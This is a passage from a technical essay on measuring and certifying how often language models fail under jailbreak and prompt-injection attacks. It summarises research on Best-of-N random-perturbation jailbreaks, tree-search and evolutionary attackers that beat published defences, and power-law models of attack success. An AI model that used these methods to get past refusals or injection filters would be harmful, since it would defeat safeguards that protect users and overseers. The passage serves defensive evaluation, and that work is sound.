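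The other condition is that the failure rate inside each class stays the same. Strigini and Littlewood state it for spacecraft, whose missions divide into launch, orbit, re-entry and landing. Engineers can calculate the reliability of a new mission from the time it spends in each mode, provided that the reliability within each mode is the same as before. A class such as "questions about chemistry" is much looser than "landing". A student and someone who wants a forbidden recipe send different prompts within it, and the model may fail far more often on one person's prompts than on the other's. Testing with students' questions therefore gives no bound on the second user's failure rate, even if the class keeps the same share of traffic.

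A developer can split such classes until the failure rate inside each is nearly constant, but each yes-or-no feature used to split them doubles the number of classes. Twenty features, such as whether the prompt is in English or asks for fiction, produce about a million classes, and testing each one 4,600 times takes nearly five billion tests. Even then, users can vary their prompts in ways those features don't capture.

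Bishop and Povyakalo also apply their formula to segments of program code instead of classes of input, because the number of segments is finite and a tester can count how often each one runs. This works for conventional software, where an unusual input often triggers code that rarely runs. It is of little use for a language model, because the model runs much the same code for every prompt and mainly the numbers it computes differ.

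Padding is still worthwhile against shifts a developer can foresee. If a service is about to open in a country whose language makes up 0.2% of the test set, a few hundred extra prompts in that language would remove a weakness. But they would do little about users who look for kinds of prompt that the tests left out.

### Copying the prompts that work

Chatbot users share jailbreaks, so a user needs no skill to send a failing prompt that someone else found. Anderson and Needham describe a similar case at a British bank, where anyone who could rewrite the magnetic strip on a card could exploit the cash machines. One criminal discovered the trick and taught it to others. The fraud led to at least two criminal trials, and the bad publicity forced the bank to change how its machines worked.

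A simple model shows how fast such copying can act. Suppose that a prompt drawn from the test profile is a failing one with probability q, and that a failing prompt fails every time. In each round, users reuse failing prompts r times as often as other prompts. The odds of a failing prompt, meaning the ratio of failing to non-failing traffic, are then multiplied by r in every round. After t rounds they are

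r^t × q/(1 − q).

With r = 10, the failing share of traffic grows as follows:

| Round | Starting from 1 in 10,000 | Starting from 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 91% | 9% |
| 6 | 99% | 50% |

An initial failure rate 100 times lower takes 100 times as many tests to demonstrate, but delays the point at which failures make up half the traffic by only two rounds. The number of rounds depends on the logarithm of the certified rate, so certifying a lower rate adds little delay once selective copying has begun. Slower copying adds more delay. If users reuse failing prompts only twice as often as other prompts, a system that starts with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 14 rounds for failures to pass half the traffic.

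The developer can also act between rounds. If it blocks a share d of the failing traffic in each round, the growth factor falls from r to r(1 − d). At r = 10 it must block more than 90% every round to stop the growth. Whether it can do so depends on how quickly it notices and fixes failures, which no test before release measures.

This illustrative model exaggerates in at least one respect, because it treats every user as someone who might copy a failing prompt. Most people who use a chatbot to draft a letter have no interest in making it fail. If only a fixed share of the traffic comes from people who copy failing prompts, the failure rate levels off near that share instead of approaching 100%.

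### A small hostile minority

Let a be the share of traffic from users who try to cause failures, and s the share of their attempts that succeed. If the certified rate q is exact for everybody else, the overall failure rate is

(1 − a)q + as.

If the certified failure rate q is 1 in 10,000, hostile users send a = 0.1% of queries, and s = 50% of those queries cause a failure, then hostile users contribute 5 failures per 10,000 queries and all other users contribute 1. The overall rate is six times the certified rate, and five out of six failures are deliberate. At this success rate, hostile users need only 0.02% of the traffic to cause as many failures as everyone else. If the developer made the model ten times as reliable for ordinary users, the overall rate would fall only from 6 to about 5.1 in 10,000.

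The calculation assumes that hostile users send as many queries as other users. If they are 0.1% of users but each runs a program that sends 100 times as many queries, they account for about 9% of traffic, and the overall failure rate is about 4.6%.

Strigini and Littlewood point out that small absolute errors in a test profile do little harm to a claim of 1 in 1,000 but would seriously undermine a claim of 1 in a million. In the mixed model, for example, if the test profile misses a hostile share of 1 in 10,000 and the success rate is again 50%, the estimated failure rate is too low by 0.00005. That error barely changes a rate of 1 in 1,000, but it makes the true rate about 50 times higher than a claimed 1 in a million.

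The certified rate remains correct, however, for the 99.9% of users who are not trying to cause failures. Strigini and Littlewood recommend separate predictions for separate environments when an average would hide a bad one, and the same reasoning favours separate figures for ordinary and hostile use. A single average would also treat all failures as equally serious, although a rare deliberate failure that gives someone dangerous instructions could matter more than a common accidental one, such as a rude remark.

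The 50% in this example is an assumption. A model that fails on 1 ordinary prompt in 10,000 might have failures that are almost impossible to find on purpose, and then s would be close to zero. How hard a small failure region is to reach depends partly on geometry.

### Failures close to nearly every input

Researchers first had reason to doubt that rare failures lie far from ordinary inputs when they studied image classifiers. A network may label nearly all photographs correctly and yet mislabel almost any of them after a change too small to see. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. One explanation is concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that contains a modest share of the points lies close to nearly all the others.

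*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*) studied a case simple enough for exact mathematics. The data were random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A neural network learned from 50 million points to tell which sphere a point lay on. It made no errors on 20 million fresh random points, which by the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5 in 10 million on its error rate.

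A search program nevertheless found mistakes by moving each point along its sphere in the direction that most increased the network's error. On the inner sphere, these mistakes were on average only 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The test bound was sound even though errors were close to typical inputs.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that a classifier's error rate on the sphere limits the average distance from a point to the nearest error. This distance is largest when all the errors lie in a cap around one pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever pole one picks, so a cap that covers even 1% of the surface must reach almost to the equator, where most of the points are. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the largest possible average distance is roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where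 Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000, from 1% to 1 in 10 million, only increases this distance from 0.10 to 0.23.

The theorem applies only if the model makes some errors. A simpler network with the right structure for the problem learned a perfect boundary from the 50 million points, so it made no errors. When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on only a million points, its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, far too low for a test to detect, but it still had adversarial examples.

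Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, came closer to real data by adding random noise to photographs. For small colour images described by 3,072 numbers, they calculated how near the closest error would be if the boundary between classes were flat. If such a classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies, which typically lie 5.54 from the original, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer. Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but the nearest errors they could find in several networks were at about the distance this calculation predicts.

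The theorem holds for any classifier, but it concerns the distance from a typical noisy image to the nearest error. For the original photographs, the paper has only the measured pattern. It also reports tests of several published defences that had turned out not to work, none of which had reduced errors in noise. So random testing can expose a false claim of robustness to small changes, although passing it doesn't establish robustness.

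Even for images, concentration explains only part of the problem. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the images, with an average distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3, much closer than the geometry required. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the limits that concentration sets for MNIST and for a collection of small photographs, and found that in most settings the best classifiers were much easier to fool than those limits required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, concludes that the sphere theorem alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

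### From images to prompts

The result that comes closest to text is in Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, which extends the argument from spheres to any concentrated space. One such space consists of inputs made of n independently drawn parts, with distance measured by the number of parts that differ. If the failure rate is q, the share of inputs within b changes of a failure is at least

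1 − e^(−b²/n)/q.

If n is the number of words in a prompt and q is 1 in 10,000, at least half of all 1,000-word prompts lie within 100 changed words of a failure. Lowering q to 1 in 100 million raises that distance only to 139 words. The proportion of words to change falls as the input gets longer, from about a third of a 100-word prompt to a tenth of a 1,000-word prompt and 1% of a 100,000-word document. If the theorem applied to text, long documents would be especially exposed.

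There is good reason to doubt that the conclusion holds for real language, because words in a sentence are far from independent, and without independence it can be false. For example, a test profile could consist of 10,000 equally likely prompts, no two of which have the same word in the same position, and a model could fail on exactly one of them. The failure rate would be 1 in 10,000, but every other prompt would be as far as possible from the failing one. Real language lies somewhere between this case and independent words, but these theorems don't establish where.

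Distance also means something different for text, because changing a few words can turn a request for a cake recipe into a request for a poison, whereas a picture of a cat is still recognisable as a cat after a few pixels change. The distance that matters is between a harmful request that the model refuses and a version of the same request that it answers. A harmful request is not a threat merely because it is close to an innocent one. A chatbot's user also doesn't have to keep the new prompt similar to the old one, so a short distance helps an attacker only if it makes the search easier.

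In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) adapt the argument to language models. They split a prompt into a concept (the information wanted) and a query (the wording around it), and let the attacker change only the query. For each concept, the model's probabilities for all possible answers form a point in a high-dimensional space. Su and colleagues bound the volume of the region from which the attacker cannot reach a jailbreak, and conclude that safety training cannot prevent jailbreaks if their assumptions hold.

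The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but still possible. Su and colleagues support this with experiments that drew harmful answers from safety-trained models by changing only how the output was sampled. The assumption is plausible for a model on its own, but a deployed service may add a separate filter that stops harmful answers before the user sees them, and a perfect filter would make the assumption false. The theorem leaves open how often an imperfect filter would fail when users choose what to send.

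### The cost of finding a failure

A failure can be nearby and still be hard to find. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding a neural network's nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But an attacker can use any error, and the researchers' search program found nearby ones in at most 1,000 steps. The program used the network's internal weights to calculate which direction to move in, which a chatbot's users usually can't do.

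*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) examines whether a classifier could be safe because finding its errors takes too much computation. In theory, it cannot be safe this way if inputs are made of independent parts, because an attack can find errors by changing only a small proportion of a long input. The attack runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), which also assumes independence, extends this to failure rates that shrink as inputs get longer, provided they shrink no faster than one over some fixed power of that length. These results rule out a general argument that rare failures must take too much computation to find, although a polynomial running time can still be far too long in practice.

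A certified rate limits how quickly someone can find failures by drawing prompts at random from the test profile. This takes 1/q attempts on average, so a certified rate of 1 in 10,000 means at least 10,000 attempts on average. Better searchers need fewer because they draw from a different distribution. If an attacker succeeds once in 50 attempts against a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the attacker has made failing prompts 200 times as likely as they were in testing, so L is at least 200. L can therefore be measured for a particular group of attackers, but only by letting them attack the model.

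Anderson and Needham's examples suggest that the answer will vary enormously. A published protocol by Denning and Sacco had only three messages, but 12 years passed before anyone noticed a disastrous flaw in it. A flaw in another protocol, which Needham had helped to design, went unnoticed for 17 years. Any expert could have examined either protocol. In the copying model, a failure this hard to find would keep the system at round zero for years. Once somebody had published it, each later user would need only one attempt.

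## Experiments with repeated attempts that do not learn from the replies

The weakest attacker asks a chatbot for something forbidden, gets a refusal and tries again, without using the refusal to word the next attempt. Such an attacker could just as well send all the attempts at once. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

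1 − (1 − p)^N.

Researchers report the results of such experiments as ASR@N, the share of attack goals achieved within N attempts. The goals are usually harmful requests from a fixed list. ASR@1 is the failure rate q under the test profile in which every input is one attacker's attempt at a randomly chosen request.

### Asking again

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without any disguise, to five models trained to refuse them. They first took one reply per request, in which the model chose the likeliest word at every step. Then they let the model sample 10,000 replies to each request:

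| Model | Requests answered harmfully in the single reply | In at least one of 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe in the first column, but repetition broke nearly three times as many requests on Llama.

Attackers do better if they also vary the request. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that randomly changes a request's spelling and capitalisation, keeps it readable, and stops at the first harmful reply or after N attempts. On 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% when asked once in plain wording. The attack got harmful replies to 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded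 on half the requests within 100 attempts each, which cost $9 in total for the 159 requests, and on 89% within 10,000. Both models date from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

The attack works mostly by chance. When Hughes and colleagues resent text prompts that had succeeded, the prompts worked again only about 30% of the time on average. A user who copied one would need about three attempts, whereas the copying model in the previous section assumed that a successful prompt works every time. The random changes still matter, because sending a request unchanged 500 times succeeded for far fewer requests than sending 500 altered versions.

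### Requests of unequal difficulty

Best-of-N succeeded on some requests within a few attempts but failed on others after thousands. The order of difficulty was similar across most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula above therefore needs a different p for each request.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive what this does to ASR@N. Let θ be the success probability per attempt for one request, and suppose that θ varies between requests according to a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1). A request with a given θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging over all requests gives the share still unbroken:

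1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − θ)^N θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1) dθ / B(α, β) = B(α, β + N)/B(α, β).

Here B is the beta function, which makes the density integrate to 1. The N failed attempts simply add N to β. Written with gamma functions, the ratio is

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)],

and for large N the second bracket approaches N^(−α). The unbroken share therefore falls as a power of the number of attempts:

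1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

The power law arises because the requests that survive N attempts are mostly those with θ below about 1/N, and under a beta distribution their share is proportional to N^(−α). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the same explanation for repeated attempts at any kind of task. The chance that one particular task stays unsolved falls exponentially, but the average over tasks falls more slowly if enough of them have very low success rates. A larger α means fewer very hard requests and a faster fall. (One remark by Feng and colleagues has this the wrong way round, but their formula is clear.)

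In one of their simulations α is 0.4 and β is 4, so the average success rate is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is 1.69, and after 1,000 attempts the unbroken share is about 1.69 × 1,000^(−0.4), or 11%. The right-hand column below shows what would happen if every request had the average rate:

| Attempts per request | ASR@N with Beta(0.4, 4) | ASR@N if every request has p = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
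| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

Using the average success rate per attempt greatly overstates how fast the share of broken requests grows. If all requests were equally hard, an attacker would need 32 attempts per request to break 95% of them, but under the beta distribution the attacker would need about 6,600. The easy requests break first, so the remaining ones are harder. A request that has resisted 1,000 attempts has on average only a 0.04% chance of breaking on the next.

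This overstatement is safe for certification. Because (1 − θ)^N is a convex function of θ, ASR@N cannot exceed 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is the average rate, however θ is distributed. If a developer certifies q on the attacker's own prompts, the certificate therefore limits the attacker's success rate over N attempts at the same confidence level. A useful limit can require many tests. A certified rate of 1 in 1,000 guarantees only that at most 63% of requests succeed within 1,000 attempts. Lowering that limit to 1% requires a certified rate of about 1 in 100,000, which takes some 460,000 tests without a failure at 99% confidence. The actual ASR@N may be far below the limit. For example, if 1 request in 1,000 always succeeds and the rest never do, ASR@N is 0.1% for any N.

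The beta distribution doesn't allow for requests that never succeed, since any request with θ above zero eventually succeeds if repeated enough. Feng and colleagues therefore add a share π of unbreakable requests, which makes ASR@N level off at 1 − π. They also note that the plain average is correct when an attacker picks a new request at random for every attempt and is content with any success. With Beta(0.4, 4), ten such attempts have a 61% chance of at least one success, compared with 41% for ten attempts at a single request. An operator worried about any harmful output should therefore use the average, while one worried about the release of a particular recipe should use the mixture.

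### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested their law on the 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks: random text changes, a model trained to append misleading text, and a model trained to rewrite requests persuasively. The targets were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and two different judges marked the replies, which made twelve combinations. For each one they counted the successes in n = 100 attempts per request, fitted α to the counts, and extrapolated from the observed ASR@100:

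ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

The beta fit's predictions of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The simpler method computes 1 − (1 − p)^N separately for each request, where p is the request's observed success rate. If a request never succeeded in 100 attempts, its predicted success rate is zero for any number of attempts, so this method predicts too few successes. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, for example, the true ASR@1000 under one judge was 92.6%, while the simpler method predicted 77.2% and the beta fit predicted 89.4%.

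Extrapolating required 15,900 replies instead of 159,000. Cutting the list to 40 requests raised the average error only to 2.9 points. But the fitted α is specific to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and these tests covered only tenfold extrapolation.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the model that appends misleading text succeeded more often than random text changes on the first attempt. By the fifteenth attempt, random changes had succeeded on more requests, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93%, compared with 75% for the model. A developer who tests each attack once per request may therefore prepare for the wrong one. The ranking of target models can change too. Angell and colleagues found Llama-3.1-8B safer than Qwen2.5-7B until they had sampled about 1,000 replies per request.

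### Does the power law hold?

Hughes and colleagues found a power law by fitting curves before anyone had derived one for jailbreaks. In their data, −log(ASR@N) fell roughly as a × N^(−b). When ASR@N is close to 1, −log(ASR@N) nearly equals the unbroken share, so the two laws agree. Fits to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points, but the predictions were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

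Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a larger departure. They added attack text, prepared in advance, to each request and then sampled k replies. Against weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B, the unbroken share fell as

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk),

where the exponential factor eventually dominates. Their theorem ties μ to the hardest requests. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and the power law holds. If even the hardest request has some minimum chance of a harmful reply, μ is positive, and attempts beyond a certain number wear down all the remaining requests at a steady rate. Against a stronger GPT model the curve stayed close to a power law even with the attack text.

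Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers another explanation for the exponential part. Any finite list of P requests has a hardest one, with success probability p_min. Once all the others have been broken, the expected unbroken share after N attempts is (1 − p_min)^N/P, which is exponential in N whatever law holds for harmful requests in general. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests against two small Qwen models, then recalculated the curve for random subsets of the requests. The more requests a subset contained, the later its exponential decline began. If the decline came from a real minimum success rate in the model, its start would not keep shifting later as the subsets grew.

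Biroli's attack added random noise to the model's input, so the result doesn't show that Halder and colleagues are wrong about prepared attack text, which may well create a real minimum. But every benchmark of a few hundred breakable requests must end in an exponential decline, so observing that decline is weak evidence for a minimum.

Biroli also disputes the power law itself. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and did not settle at a fixed value. Biroli replaces the beta distribution with an approximately log-normal one that contains fewer extremely hard requests. Fitted to 100 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000, it predicted the unbroken share to within a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen models, while the beta law of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. This is good evidence against a fixed exponent on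 those models, but it comes from one list of requests, and nobody has repeated the comparison on a leading commercial model.

A developer who assumes a fixed exponent could underestimate the attacker. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, 26% of requests survive 100 attempts. With a fixed exponent of 0.4, 4.2% would survive 10,000 attempts, but only 1.7% would if the exponent doubled steadily to 0.8 over that range.

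### What the judge counts as a success

Every further attempt is also another chance for the judge to mark a harmless reply as harmful. A judge that does so once in 1,000 replies would produce an ASR@1000 of 63% for a model that never failed. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every apparent success by hand. In Biroli's audit of replies from one of the Qwen models, human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the main judge's verdicts that a reply was harmful, and with 79% of a stricter judge's. The extrapolations worked about equally well with either judge, but the success rates are not rates of real harm.

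Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times each. ASR@100 was 100% when they counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and 50% when another model scored how specific and convincing the reply was. For requests translated into languages with little training data, the average across three target models was 96.0% by the first method and 2.7% by the scoring model. On one target, 31 of the 50 replies selected for judging only translated the request back into English.

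The number of replies allowed mattered as much. On the same target, a method that rewrites the request scored 32 points higher than a fictional-scenario method when the rewriting method could generate up to 25 replies and the fictional-scenario method only one. When each could generate at most five replies, and the rewriting method ran one search instead of five, the rewriting method scored 50 points lower.

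Randomness in the judge can also inflate measured success rates. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested Best-of-N and three other attacks. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one to count an attack as successful, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop vanished when they removed the judge's randomness. Their test used few prompts, so these figures are rough.

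### Forecasting the worst prompt

ASR@N describes repeated attempts at a known list of requests. A developer who has tested only a thousand prompts may also want to know how bad the worst of a million future prompts will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question using the elicitation probability of a prompt, which is the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour (f(x) in the earlier sections). Even if every reply in the test was harmless, some prompts had higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones indicate how the maximum grows as the number of prompts increases.

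The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type. The share S(ψ) of prompts that score above ψ then satisfies, for high scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

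They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is the score at which the line reaches S = 1/n.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has one above 0.001. Then −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or 0.75 times its earlier value. On the fitted line, every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by 0.75 again. The worst prompt in 10,000 should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, the worst in 100,000 about 2%, and the worst in a million about 5%.

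To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to produce one specific harmful sentence in reply, which takes much less computation than sampling replies. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A log-normal fit to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the highest probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any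 prompt's probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

A forecast of this kind can estimate rarer failures than a certified rate can cover, because 1,000 tests without a failure can certify a rate no lower than about 0.3% at 95% confidence and don't show which prompts came close to failing. But the forecast has no guaranteed confidence level, and it depends on a tail shape that ten data points can hardly confirm.

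The specific sentence was a stand-in for all the harmful replies a model might give. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful reply. They alter the model to be less safe, sample replies from the altered version, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average weight across all samples, counting harmless replies as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate. With 500 samples they could measure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary replies would include no harmful ones 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, so it suits developers better than outside testers.

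Angell and colleagues also had a model rephrase each request 25 times, without any attempt at deception, and the estimated chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A low rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence that the rate will be low when another user words the same request differently.

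They then used 30% of the 7,725 rephrased requests to predict the highest risk among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because the remaining set was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split puts rephrasings of the same request in both sets.

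Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to non-adaptive attackers. They assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts and differ only in number. They suggest building test sets from earlier traffic or a small trial release, but acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their prompts to the model's replies. The line fitted to the ten highest scores does not apply to attackers who do this.

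## Experiments with automated attackers that adapt

An adaptive attacker reads each reply before writing the next prompt. In recent experiments the attacker is usually another language model, often one that no longer refuses harmful requests, so it can try hundreds of prompts without human help. Because each prompt depends on earlier replies, the attempts are not independent, and curves fitted to repeated sampling may not apply. Researchers can measure the effect of adaptation by running fixed and adaptive attacks against the same model.

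### Fixed templates and tailored prompts

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks against three of Anthropic's models, using 7,826 harmful requests. One attack, fixed obfuscation, applies the same six transformations to every request, such as an encoding or a role-play frame. In the persuasion attack, an attacker model rewrites each request once to make it more persuasive, without access to the target's reply. In iterative refinement, the attacker model rewrites the prompt after each refusal, using the text of the refusal, for up to 12 rounds. Tree search tries several versions of a prompt at once, scores the replies and continues from the most promising versions, for up to three rounds.

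| Attack | Learns from replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obfuscation | no | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Persuasion | no | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (some topics only) | yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree search | yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Tree search broke at least 8 times as many requests as fixed obfuscation on Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as many on Fable 5. The 80 successes of fixed obfuscation against Opus 4.8 can have broken at most 80 requests, or 1.0% of the list, while tree search broke 8.5%. For Fable 5 the figures are at most 0.2% and 5.0%. Counting requests is fairer than comparing success rates per attempt, which were 50 times as high for tree search on Opus 4.8 and almost 140 times as high on Fable 5, because the two methods define an attempt differently. An attempt with fixed obfuscation is a single prompt,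 and each model received 46,956 of them, six for every request. An attempt with tree search is a whole search, which on Franco's settings can use up to 24 prompts if it starts from a single prompt.

Learning from replies accounts for only part of this gap. About half of tree search's successes against Fable 5 (247 of 477 in Franco's count by round) came in the first round, when the attacker in the standard form of the method has not yet seen a reply. The attacker has, however, already written a framing for the particular request, which a fixed template cannot do. The persuasion attack also tailors its framing to the request and, without any feedback, did nearly as well as tree search against Fable 5.1. A developer who tests only with well-known templates will therefore miss many prompts that an attacker could find on the first try. Testing for these prompts is easier than testing for a full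 search, because they do not depend on the model's replies and the ordinary binomial bound applies to them.

Fable 5's advantage under tree search came partly from not answering. Across persuasion and tree search combined, it returned an empty reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, tree search succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. An attacker still faces the lower overall rate, but that rate may rise if the model is changed to answer more often.

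The rates also depend on the judges. Five models from five companies reviewed every reply that a faster scorer had flagged, and Franco counted a success if at least four of them called the reply harmful. For persuasion and tree search combined, the rate for Opus 4.8 would have been 10.4% if one judge had been enough and 1.4% if all five had needed to agree. The first version of the study, from June 2026, used a majority of three judges. One of these confirmed at least 99% of the flagged replies, so a success nearly always required only one vote from the other two.

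Failure rates also differ widely between topics, so the average can be far from the rate an attacker interested in only one topic faces. In the same two attacks, Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7% of attempts about phishing and ransomware, and Fable 5.1 on none. On psychological manipulation, Fable 5.1 failed 45.6% of the time, more than five times its average of 8.2%.

### Twelve defences under a stronger attack

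Developers of a new defence usually report a low attack success rate that they measured themselves. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences using attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to turn it against its user. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

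MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a published attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. The new attack raised the rate to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against known jailbreaks, failed on every request in HarmBench. Data Sentinel, which checks for injections with a hidden test question, had a published miss rate near zero. The attacker evaded it in every case and made the model carry out the wrong task with more than 80% accuracy.

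For most of the AgentDojo tests, Nasr and colleagues used a search program modelled on evolution. It keeps a pool of earlier attempts, and at each step a language model reads some of them, together with the target's responses and a score, and writes new variants. The program had up to 800 queries for each scenario, which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The table compares it with a fixed attack text that comes with AgentDojo:

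| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed text | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
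| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini without a defence is the clearest case of a valid bound that does not apply to an adaptive attacker. The fixed attack text failed in all 80 scenarios, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.7% on its success rate. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of them, about 20 times the bound, and needed a median of 58 queries when it succeeded.

Resistance to the fixed text was also a poor predictor of resistance to the search. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B retrained against known attacks, and the retraining cut the fixed text's success rate from 35% to 5%. The search still succeeded in 96% of scenarios, compared with 100% for the original model, although the median number of queries rose from 14 to 37.

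The attackers had advantages that an ordinary user would lack. The search program had access to the confidence scores of the filters it was trying to evade, and a second attack method, based on reinforcement learning, received the section of each paper that explained the defence. But attacks can succeed without such information. Against MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice and compares its actions, a search without information about how the defence worked succeeded in 76% of attacks on Llama 3.3 70B. With that information, it succeeded in 95%.

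Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on extra instructions, such as Spotlighting, add no robustness. Their results for GPT-5 Mini are less clear, because Spotlighting lowered the success rate of the search from 75% to 47%. Results vary widely between single runs of the search, and more queries might have removed the difference. The researchers also left out agents that fix their plan before reading any outside material, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected.

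### Adapting once and reusing the result

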